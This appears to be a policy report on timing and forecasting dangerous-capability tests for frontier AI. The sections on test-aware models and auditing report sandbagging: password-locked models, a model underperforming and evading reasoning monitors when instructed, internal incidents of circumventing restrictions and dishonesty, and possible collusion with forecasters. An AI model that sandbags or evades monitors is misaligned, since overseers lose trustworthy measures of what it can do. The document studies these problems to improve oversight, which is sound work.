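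Britain's AI Security Institute has suggested tying tests to events instead. It would test when a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, when its developer adds tools or fine-tuning options, and when outside research gives users new ways to draw out its abilities. These triggers would catch much of what a schedule based on compute misses. They would also occur often, and each would start another round of testing with its own delay.

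### Employees as the first users

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for deceptive behavior, expects that some systems may only ever be used inside the company. A test scheduled for the time of release would then never take place.

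Anthropic used to let employees work with a new model version as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. Mythos Preview improved so much in training that the company added a 24-hour check before employees could use it in agent tools, which let a model act on internal systems. Staff ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including replaying a week of real coding requests and trying to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and wider internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic published its full assessment six weeks later, on 7 April.

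The most concerning behaviors appeared during internal use after the 24-hour check, and Anthropic acknowledged that the check had missed them. It recorded a few dozen significant incidents during that use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. The check looked mainly for bad conduct rather than dangerous ability, but it shows what a short test can miss. Testers had too few long working sessions to study, and the time limit led them to focus on blatant failures.

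If a behavior occurs in a fraction p of a model's outputs, testers need about 3/p independent outputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. In its monitoring, Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of outputs, so testers would need at least 30,000 samples. It found clearly dishonest acts in less than 0.0002 percent, which would require at least 1.5 million. A small group of testers will struggle to produce that many realistic samples in a day.

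One remedy is a longer wait. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that developers register each saved version of a leading model with an auditor, then wait a fixed period before making it available for internal work. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Training could continue during the wait, because blocking it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. The wait would protect against harm from internal use, but not against theft of the weights. In the 100-day run above, a model registered at 16 units would also pass 24 units during any wait longer than 12.5 days.

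In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton goes further and proposes letting companies do their own research only with models they have released. Brinton calculates that Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by an average of about 5 points on a capability index from late February to late September 2026. The Mythos Preview case weakens the case for both proposals to some extent, because monitored internal use revealed the worst behavior. Testers would need a substitute for that use during the waiting period.

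Outside testing has usually come later still, on the final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo also wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions and the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has a stake in the argument, but the point about timing holds whoever does the testing.

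### What automated tests can speed up

Cheap automated tests can shorten both the wait for testing and the testing. OpenAI built a growing suite of them to keep up with more frequent updates, and has experts do "deep dives" to check that the tests measure the right things. Anthropic used automated tests to decide which models needed thorough testing.

Frequent quick tests can shorten the delay considerably. If the developer in the running example runs one at every 1.2x increase in effective compute, the model passes the alert level just above 4 units and a quick test detects this by 4.8 units instead of 16. Going from 4.8 to 24 units takes 30 days, so a month of thorough testing would just fit without a pause.

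That works only if the quick test can detect the alert level. Mythos Preview saturated many of Anthropic's most objective tests, scoring too close to the maximum for them to measure how much more it could do. Anthropic then had to rely on performance trends, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and on employees' impressions, which it called subjective. It also discovered oversights late in the process that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. Automated scoring still requires judgment about cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results show.

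Long tasks are also hard to test. Anthropic's automated auditor, a program that stages test scenarios for a model, could not easily simulate very long working sessions convincingly. The company now plans to rehearse its checks on earlier versions and run more tests inside the agent software its employees use. Rehearsals should save preparation time, and the more realistic setting may reveal failures that short tests miss, but people will still have to interpret the results.

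## When tests miss what a model can do

The buffer calculation so far assumes that a model with 16 units of effective compute gets the test scores expected at that level. In practice, testers often fail to draw out everything a model can do. When that happens, the alert comes late even if every test runs on schedule.

A test result is only a lower bound on a model's ability, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have reached the best a model can do. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error) in the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. With better scaffolding from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

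Even a perfect score is a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so the company built a new set from 20 newer flaws. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

Tests can miss an ability because the prompts or tools are weak, because safety training makes the model refuse, because someone invents a better technique for eliciting the ability after the test, or because the model detects the test and behaves differently. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

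### Weak prompts and missing tools

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures how much ability a poor setup can hide in units of training compute. The method adds an enhancement to a model trained with compute C and measures the new score. It then estimates C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

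Toolformer is a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train, compared with about 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, but it beat GPT-3 on factual, mathematical and date questions. The gain on those questions was therefore equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Toolformer gained almost nothing on translation, although it had a translation tool.

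| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20x on some benchmarks | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step (chain of thought) | over 9x on many benchmarks | none | 10x |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | over 10x in coding | none | about 80x |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26x in mathematics | about 0.05% | 200x |
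| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | about 5x in science, over 67x in mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

Most of the enhancements in the survey gained more than 5x, and many gained more than 20x. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and don't put much confidence in any single figure. Researchers tend to report benchmarks where their technique does well. The chain-of-thought figure is probably too high, because the large model in that comparison was undertrained for its size, and data from newer models gave smaller gains. The measure also doesn't work when no model can do the task without the enhancement, as with many agent tasks. This matters because several of the dangerous abilities in companies' policies are agent tasks.

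The survey is also dated. Developers now train models to reason before they answer, so an ordinary test in 2026 already includes some of the gains in the table. More recent work suggests that the remaining gains depend heavily on the task. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared models trained to imitate written-out reasoning with models trained only to follow instructions. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter instruction model matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model with a fifth of the training compute. On open-ended tasks, the reasoning models came close to, and sometimes reached, the best accuracy available for the compute used per answer. Bengio and colleagues likewise find that letting models compute for longer helps most with complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

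*Scale or Reason?* examines whether reasoning is worth its cost, a question that matters less when the ability is dangerous. The reasoning models in the paper wrote answers 7 to 15 times as long as the other models' answers. The extra length is a serious expense for a company with millions of users, but not for someone who needs only one answer.

Repeated attempts are another cheap way to get more out of a model. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

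1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, ten attempts give a 40 percent chance of at least one success, and a hundred give more than 99 percent. Repeated attempts help an attacker who can recognise a success, as a hacker usually can. They help much less with a laboratory procedure that takes weeks to check. Anthropic's early tests made some allowance for repeated attempts by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 percent of the time.

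Anthropic disclosed gaps in its later tests, including the lack of best-of-N sampling (taking the best of several attempts) and chain-of-thought prompting. It judged the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" to be low and began to track such gaps systematically. An employee who had worked on the policy later said more precisely that the tests had missed a significant amount of ability, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

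This was a reasonable defense of the 2024 decisions, but it holds only if a model is still far below the threshold after allowing for what the tests missed. If tests understate capability by a factor of 5, a model that appears to be 30x below a threshold is really 6x below it, and one that appears to be 4x below has already crossed it. The defense was therefore weakening by 2025, when several developers could no longer rule out that their models gave novices meaningful help with weapons.

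OpenAI has since dealt with one part of the problem by running capability tests for its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 at the maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". That accounts for thinking time, but testers with better scaffolding, more attempts or fine-tuning might still get a higher score.

### Refusals

A model that refuses to answer a test question about pathogens may still be able to answer it. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic warned of such false negatives and required "proper effort" to avoid them. It also based its ASL-3 threshold on a model's underlying knowledge and abilities, even if safety training kept the model from using them. Anthropic reasoned that someone who stole the model could almost certainly remove that training for less than 1 percent of the cost of the original training run.

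Developers can test a version of the model that refuses less or not at all. OpenAI reported Astra's ExploitBench results for a special-access configuration rather than the one ordinary customers get. Developers can also correct the score for refusals. In its biology tests, OpenAI identifies refusals with probes, which read a model's internal activity, and counts them as successes.

Suppose a model solves 40 percent of the tasks, fails 30 percent and refuses 30 percent. Its raw score is 40 percent. If it would have done as well on the refused tasks as on the others, its true score is about 57 percent. OpenAI's method counts refusals as successes and gives 70 percent. Erring high makes sense for a safety threshold, but the corrected score also rises when a developer trains its model to refuse more, so a jump from one model to the next may reflect stricter safety training instead of greater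 ability. The 70 percent is also an upper bound only with respect to refusals, because with better tools the model might have solved some of the tasks it failed.

### Techniques that arrive after the test

A tester who uses every known technique can still miss capabilities that a later technique would reveal. The 2023 survey gives several examples of enhancements that built on earlier ones. In one, researchers first had a second model grade candidate answers by whether the final result was correct. Training the grader on each step of the reasoning later added about 8x in mathematics on top of the earlier gain. A tester who had used the older grader would have wrongly considered the test complete.

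Multiplying these gains would give absurdly large numbers. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns from applying several enhancements to the same task, though they lacked the data to measure this. Some techniques, such as taking a majority vote among answers, may be one-time gains. But larger models often benefit more than small ones, so a technique that barely helped the last model may matter for the next.

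Many people can make these improvements, because fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01 percent as much as training a leading model. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend a safety buffer at release as well as during training, so that a model stays below the dangerous level even after outsiders improve it.

Testers can anticipate some of these gains. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned small models on puzzles and scored them by a single attempt and by whether any of 16 attempts succeeded. Fine-tuning on bare solutions raised the single-attempt score at every scale, but it raised the 16-attempt score less as the models got larger. It seems mainly to have made the models more reliable at puzzles they could already solve occasionally, so a tester who had given them 16 attempts before fine-tuning would have anticipated much of the gain. Including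 written-out reasoning in the fine-tuning raised the 16-attempt score further, especially on harder puzzles, and repeated attempts before fine-tuning would not have revealed this further gain.

### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, lists such evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment tests can show.

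The concern is that a model that recognises a test may "sandbag", or conceal what it can do. Recognition does not by itself lower a capability score, and students usually try harder when they know they are being examined. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform and evade monitoring, the model did so undetected by the monitors that read its reasoning. This shows that the model can sandbag, but not that it does so unprompted.

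Testers have trouble spotting sandbagging even when they are looking for it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest between two teams at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. A red team trained five models, two of them to do badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password had to raise each of these models' scores by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the testers.

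The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and probe the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, flagging all three honest models as sandbaggers and missing one of the actual sandbaggers. It then had another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models on up to 16 correct answers. It got two of the five right, which is still worse than guessing. The hardest sandbaggers to detect were those the red team had trained to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model.

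Recovering the hidden ability was much easier. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, which made it a poor way to identify the sandbagging ones. But an if-then commitment depends on what a model can do, not on why it scored badly earlier, so a developer can use the higher score.

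Later experiments got similar results with other methods. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) altered the internal activity of eleven password-locked models without changing their weights. On multiple-choice reasoning, this recovered as much capability as fine-tuning did. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) targeted particular attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, both in models trained to underperform and in models told to. This had little effect on accuracy when the models were answering honestly.

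These results are encouraging, but most of the models had artificial locks. Taylor and colleagues caution that such models may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags without being deliberately made to. Their method also failed when they trained a model on correct answers to a different test, and training it not to refuse failed too. Testers therefore need a correct answer to the task in question, which they have for a multiple-choice exam. But Barnett and Thiergart note that for an ability beyond human experts, such as finding a new type of security flaw, there may be no examples to train on.

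### The full buffer condition

Hidden ability adds a third factor, h, to the earlier condition B ≥ r × g, making it B ≥ r × g × h. Here B is the buffer, r is the interval between tests, g is the growth while people test and decide, and h is the factor by which the tests understate a model's effective compute.

In the running example, the alert level is just above 4 units and the threshold is near 24. Suppose h is 5. At 16 units, the model scores as a well-tested model would at 3.2, so the test doesn't raise the alert when it should. At 64 units, it scores as a well-tested model would at 12.8, which raises the alert, but by then the run is complete and the model is at 2.7 times the threshold.

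In the worst case, with the alert level at A, the model can reach almost A × h without raising the alert. It can then grow by r before the next test and by g before the decision, which takes it to A × h × r × g. The threshold is at B × A, so the buffer must satisfy

B ≥ r × g × h.

With a 4x interval, 1.5x growth and 5x hidden ability, the buffer must be at least 30x, not 6x.

| Hidden ability | Buffer needed | Worst overshoot with a 6x buffer |
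|---|---|---|
| none | 6x | none |
| 1.7x (six months of post-training gains at 3x a year) | 10x | 1.7x |
| 5x | 30x | 5x |
| 20x | 120x | 20x |

The 5x figure is illustrative and comes from the low end of the 2023 survey. Nobody has measured h for a current model on a dangerous task, and a developer that tests well might bring it close to 1. The factors can also overlap, because the growth rate of 35x a year already includes post-training gains. A developer that uses that rate for g shouldn't count the same gains again in h.

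A 30x buffer would be hard to use. It puts the alert level at 0.8 units, below the 1 unit where the training run to 64 units begins. The alert would be due before the developer had trained anything new, so the evaluation gate would amount to a decision made before training. The developer would also have to predict the distance from warning sign to danger across a factor of 30, when Anthropic already lacked confidence in its predictions across a factor of 6.

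Shrinking the factors is better. If a developer tests at every 2x, limits growth during testing (g) to 1.2x and reduces hidden ability to 2x, it needs a buffer of only 4.8x. But better elicitation takes time, which raises g unless training pauses.

No buffer is large enough to catch a model that sandbags well. The condition assumes that scores rise as the model improves, even if they rise late. A model that imitates a fixed weaker one gets the same score at 16 units as at 64, so its score never triggers the alert. The only protection is to recover the hidden ability before scoring the model.

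Anthropic's 2023 policy handled part of the problem by including in its threshold any capability that cheap post-training could bring out with the best techniques the company knew at the time. Under this definition, the test must include chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N sampling. A developer that leaves them out has tested for the wrong threshold, rather than used up some of its buffer. If testers apply every known cheap technique, the buffer has to cover only techniques invented later and any capabilities the testers still fail to bring out.

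The policy's limit of 1 percent of training cost would have covered most of the techniques in the 2023 survey, but not the fine-tuning on scientific text, which cost about 10 percent. For a run that costs several hundred million dollars, the limit allows several million, which is more than most criminals have but which a state could easily afford. Because the policy referred to techniques known at the time, the publication of a better method could move a finished model across the threshold without any further training. The policy had a procedure for a released model that turned out to be stronger than its tests had shown, but customers would already be using the model by then.

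### Forecasts fitted to the same scores

Refusals and sandbagging can indirectly distort a forecast made before training, because forecasters usually fit their curves to the scores of earlier models. If those scores all understate ability by the same factor of 5, the curve can fit perfectly and still put the threshold at 120 units instead of 24. A forecast gate would then allow the run to 64 units. A factor of 5 makes the forecast about five months late at 35x growth a year, or nine months late at 9x.

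The error in the curve depends on whether tests miss the same amount of ability in every model. If larger models gain more from enhancements that the testers leave out, tests miss more ability as models grow, so the curve rises too slowly as well as too late. If testers improve their methods from one model to the next, the curve rises too steeply because part of the rise comes from better testing rather than better models, though this error at least leads to caution.

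Forecasters could use pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on prompts or refusals. But to determine what a given loss means for bioweapons or hacking, they still need test scores from models whose loss they know, and the errors in those scores carry over into the forecast. Barnett and Thiergart argue that forecasting requires all the assumptions behind a test of a current model, including good elicitation, plus others about the order in which abilities appear.

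Testers can't try a prompting method that doesn't exist yet, but forecasters can allow for it by extrapolating from how fast such methods have improved. If that rate is 3x a year, a model that stays in use for two years needs an allowance of 9x. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* gives some evidence that the effect of fine-tuning can be predicted too. It found that among models of the same size, those that were stronger after pretraining were also stronger after fine-tuning. However, its largest training run used about 300,000 times less compute than common estimates for GPT-4, and a stable ranking doesn't show how large the gains will be.

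A forecast can also expose a bad test. If earlier models followed a steady trend and a new one scores far below it, the testers have reason to suspect a poor setup or sandbagging and to try fine-tuning before accepting the result. This works only if the earlier scores were sound, because if every model in the series sandbagged to the same degree, the new score would still match the forecast.

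## Deciding from a forecast made before training

With a forecast gate, a developer uses its training plan to estimate the probability that the finished model will pass a capability threshold. If that probability is above a preset limit, the safeguards must be ready before the run begins. In the running example, the developer has a model at 1 unit of effective compute and plans a run to 64 units. The threshold is near 24 units, but the developer has only an estimate of where it is.

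### From a training plan to a probability

The developer multiplies the planned compute by the expected efficiency of its methods, then reads the expected loss off a curve fitted to its earlier runs. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05, a 64x increase in that product lowers the loss by about 19 percent. The loss prediction is the most dependable part of the forecast. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. The prediction can fail if the developer changes its methods partway, or if they work differently in a large model than in the small ones used to fit the curve.

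The errors grow in the next step, predicting what the model can do from its loss. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used small models to predict the scores of two larger ones, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks. The predictions were within 2 percentage points on four benchmarks and off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four, where scores also varied considerably between neighboring checkpoints. Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because, unlike pretraining loss, they depend on how much probability a model gives to each particular wrong answer.

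A dangerous ability is harder to predict than an ordinary benchmark score. Earlier models may all score zero on it, so there is no trend to extend. The forecaster then has to use an easier task as a stand-in and guess how much harder the dangerous task is.

The loss curve also omits post-training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A gate based on loss alone would have treated o3 as no more dangerous than GPT-4o. The forecaster therefore needs to estimate separately how much the planned reinforcement learning will add, which may be a lot. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. At a fixed base-model loss, scores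 still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

The last step turns the prediction into a probability. Suppose the forecaster's best estimate of the threshold is T = 24 units, uncertain by a factor of k, so that there is about a two-thirds chance that the true value lies between T/k and T × k. If the errors follow a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, a run to C units passes the threshold with probability

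P = Φ(ln(C / T) / ln k),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Planned run | Threshold uncertain by a factor of 2 | Uncertain by a factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 0.5% | 10% |
| 8 units | 6% | 21% |
| 16 units | 28% | 38% |
| 64 units | 92% | 76% |

With a limit of 10 percent, the developer could train to about 10 units without new safeguards in the first case, but only to about 4 in the second. In both cases, it would have to prepare safeguards before the planned run to 64 units. Better forecasting is therefore very useful to a developer that wants to make medium-sized runs.

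The weak point is k, which a forecaster usually estimates from past errors. Those errors don't include the effect of a change that hasn't happened yet. T is no better founded, because Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about the distance between a warning sign and the danger apply fully to it.

### Proposals for forecast triggers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) argued for predicting dangerous capabilities before training. A developer that could do this would have time to set up security for the model's weights before training began. The paper identified the main obstacle as the "unexpected capabilities problem," meaning that dangerous capabilities can arise without anyone foreseeing them and may go unnoticed until after release.

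METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers that trail the leading companies, comes close to basing decisions on a forecast made before training. The developer fits scaling laws to estimate how much training compute its models would need to exceed each threshold. It discusses these estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months, and its chief executive gets regular forecasts of when its models will reach the thresholds.

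Once its models are strong enough to need full testing, a developer must write a "pre-scaleup safety case" before it trains its leading models further. It must use test results, scaling laws and transcripts to show that the next increase in scale won't cross a dangerous threshold for which the developer lacks safeguards. A third party must approve the case, and the developer may not train beyond what the approved case allows. The template doesn't set a probability, so the reviewers must decide how much doubt is acceptable.

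The template would also make the weakest step easier to check. Developers would publish the benchmark scores below which they feel confident that a model lacks the dangerous ability, and their best estimate of the scores a model with the ability would get. Later results could then show that a developer had linked the ability to the wrong scores.

A developer that trails the leaders also has an easier forecasting problem. Other companies have already trained models at the next scale, and the template lists some of their scores for reference, so the trailing developer is mostly interpolating where a leader would have to extrapolate. METR warns that the template's measures may be inadequate for the most advanced developers.

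Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that a government agency or its contractor, rather than the developer, produce the forecasts. It would run several forecasting models, built on leading AI models, with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if current or planned work continued. Developers would need authorization for training runs and deployments above a set level of forecast risk. Abaluck thinks the most natural response to a high forecast is a pause, which would end after the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

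Abaluck would base decisions on forecasts mainly because tests may detect a dangerous change only after it has happened, or never detect it if nobody measures the relevant ability. Automated forecasters could also update their estimates much more often than people can, but they are not yet accurate enough to use alone. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the best language models now seem comparable to the median of public forecasts but still do worse than "superforecasters", people with a record of unusual accuracy. Abaluck would use superforecasters alongside the models until the models catch up. He wants researchers to test first whether inside information would give the models an advantage.

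### Gaming, false alarms and unanswerable questions

A developer controls most of the inputs to its own forecast. It can choose which small runs to include in the curve, or plan a run just below the limit and then extend it. METR's rule against training beyond the approved size prohibits the extension. Selective use of runs is harder to detect, because whoever checks the forecast has to know which runs the developer left out.

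A company could also manipulate the loss itself. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, yet its measured loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but subtler changes, such as a new training objective or an odd way of splitting text into tokens, might be either legitimate research or evasion. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training algorithms and datasets, and possibly train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

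Under Abaluck's scheme, the problem lies in the developer's records rather than its numbers, because companies might hide information from the forecasters, and AI models might hide code or collude with the forecasters. Abaluck proposes criminal liability for deliberate concealment and a varied set of forecasting models whose identity the companies don't know. Abaluck concedes that regulators probably can't entirely prevent models from hiding code, and suggests that the forecasters raise their estimates to allow for what stays hidden.

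Vague questions lead to forecasts that nobody can score. OpenAI forecast "further transformative capabilities" in the next band of loss, for example, but didn't name the capabilities. Abaluck would write questions as precisely as a betting contract. In Abaluck's example, forecasters estimate the chance that, if OpenAI deploys GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least 1 million people by 1 June 2029, with access to the model as a substantial cause.

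Such a question, however precise, isn't useful for checking the forecaster. If OpenAI adds the safeguards, the question never resolves. If it doesn't, the answer will almost certainly be no, which is consistent with a forecast of either 0.1 percent or 3 percent. Abaluck would therefore check the forecasters on more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents. That tests their general skill, but a forecaster who predicts release dates well may still predict pandemics badly.

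A forecast that a model will pass a capability threshold is easier to score, since the developer can test the finished model, but evidence accumulates slowly. OpenAI's published loss record covers 13 base models from about four years. Suppose a forecaster had given each model a 1 percent chance of passing the threshold when the true chance was 5 percent. If the cases were independent, the chance that none of the 13 passed would be 0.95¹³, or 51 percent, so the forecaster would more likely than not have seemed well calibrated.

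False alarms are common when the event is rare. If 5 of 100 planned runs would cross a threshold, a gate might catch 4 of them and also flag 15 of the 95 harmless ones, so 15 of its 19 alarms would be false. Whether that is acceptable depends on the costs. If preparing the safeguards early costs K, and training a dangerous model without them causes expected harm H, the safeguards are worth requiring when P, the forecast probability that the model will be dangerous, is greater than K / H. With K at $200 million and H at $10 billion, P only has to exceed 2 percent, so a high rate of false alarms is acceptable. If the safeguards cost ten times as much, P has to exceed 20 percent.

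Abaluck says that a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would require immediate action, but otherwise leaves the choice of limit to later work. That figure is too high for an ordinary trigger, because nearly everyone would agree to act at that level of risk, and regulators need a rule for cases in which people disagree.

The rule must also specify whose probability counts. Suppose five forecasters give 4, 6, 9, 12 and 30 percent. Their median is 9 percent and their mean is about 12, so with a limit of 10 percent, whether the run may start depends on which average the rule uses. Abaluck wants a preset rule for combining different risks into one headline figure, and a regulator would need another for combining forecasters' estimates. If the developer's own staff make the estimate, it binds nobody else, and the executives who want the run can ask for a second opinion. The same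 weakness affects a threshold that a company meets by what it observes "or expects", as in the current Anthropic policy discussed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasts of ordinary benchmark scores have been reasonably accurate about a year ahead. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared predicting scores directly from release date or training compute with first estimating a general measure of capability. It forecast that by the start of 2026, the best agents would solve 87 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repairs, and agents with little elicitation would solve 54 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 81 percent in November 2025, 6 points below the forecast for the best agents. That error was much smaller than the 33-point gap between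 the two forecasts, so to predict the score accurately, a forecaster would also have had to know how much effort testers would put into elicitation.

There is less evidence about forecasts of dangerous abilities. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 models for skills such as hacking and self-proliferation, and asked eight professional forecasters when future models would do well on the tests. Their median dates for the different abilities fell between 2025 and 2029. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench in 2026 suggests that hacking, at least, arrived within that period. The comparison is loose, because the forecasters were predicting results on other tests. A five-year range is also too wide to settle whether a particular training run should go ahead.

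METR's time horizons provide a longer record, and the trend changed while people were using it. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* recounts that only six data points supported this. With later data, the estimate fell to about 3.5 months. Over two years, the old estimate implies growth of 11x and the new one about 116x. A forecaster who waited for firm evidence of the change would have underestimated the horizon by a growing factor.

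An error in a trend's starting level can affect a one-year forecast more than an error in its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the same results, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.5 months, a shift that large makes the predicted date of crossing a threshold wrong by about four months, while a 10 percent error in the doubling time adds up to only about a month over a year.

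Steps of equal size on the scale may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI models as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extrapolating the rate of progress from the easier stretch would have predicted success on the longer tasks too early.

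Another error in the same direction may be much larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with the length of tasks that models complete in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If both measures doubled every 3.5 months, the benchmark forecast would be about a year and a half early. Naam also finds that the gap is widening. The difference matters a good deal for a threshold on messy work, such as automating AI research. It is less reassuring about hacking, where an attacker can pick targets that suit the model and try again after each failure.

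### The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss

A forecast fitted to OpenAI's earlier loss record would have badly underestimated the fall in loss in 2026. At the rates Cotra and Denain fitted, a regulator who in February extended the 2022–2025 line by ten months would have predicted a fall of about 0.02, whereas the new line, about seven times as steep, gives 0.13. The difference is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5, which overfeed.news lists at about 0.99, and GPT-4, at about 0.91. On the old trend, OpenAI would have needed until about the start of 2032 to reach a fall of 0.13.

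METR now estimates the size of the break at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely. He also reports that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could also have distorted the comparison.

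The cause of the break matters more for a forecast gate than its exact size. gw (2026) offers an undramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once in a model known as Spud, which appeared around March 2026. The company could then do several larger training runs in quick succession on chips it already had. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true but thinks any other explanation has to beat it.

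If gw is right, OpenAI's forecasters could have predicted much of the acceleration, because they knew that the earlier runs had disappointed and how much compute the next ones would use. Their curve of loss against effective compute might have shown no break. The acceleration would have surprised outsiders who had only release dates. This is a good argument for giving auditors access to training plans, as METR and Abaluck propose. But if the jump came from new methods that nobody had tried at scale, inside access would have helped much less.

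Predicting the loss correctly would still not have been enough to predict the models' abilities. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's record, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while the models gained a great deal from reasoning and other post-training. In 2026 the loss improved faster, but Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a matching break in trend. A forecaster who expected abilities to speed up as much as the loss did would have raised a false alarm.

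Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and that using it better can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. This hypothesis appears in a research note, which METR describes as less reviewed than its reports. If it is correct, a forecaster needs at least two trends, one for the base model and one for the gains from longer output. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who points out that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is a fair criticism of any gate that relies on loss to predict a new ability.

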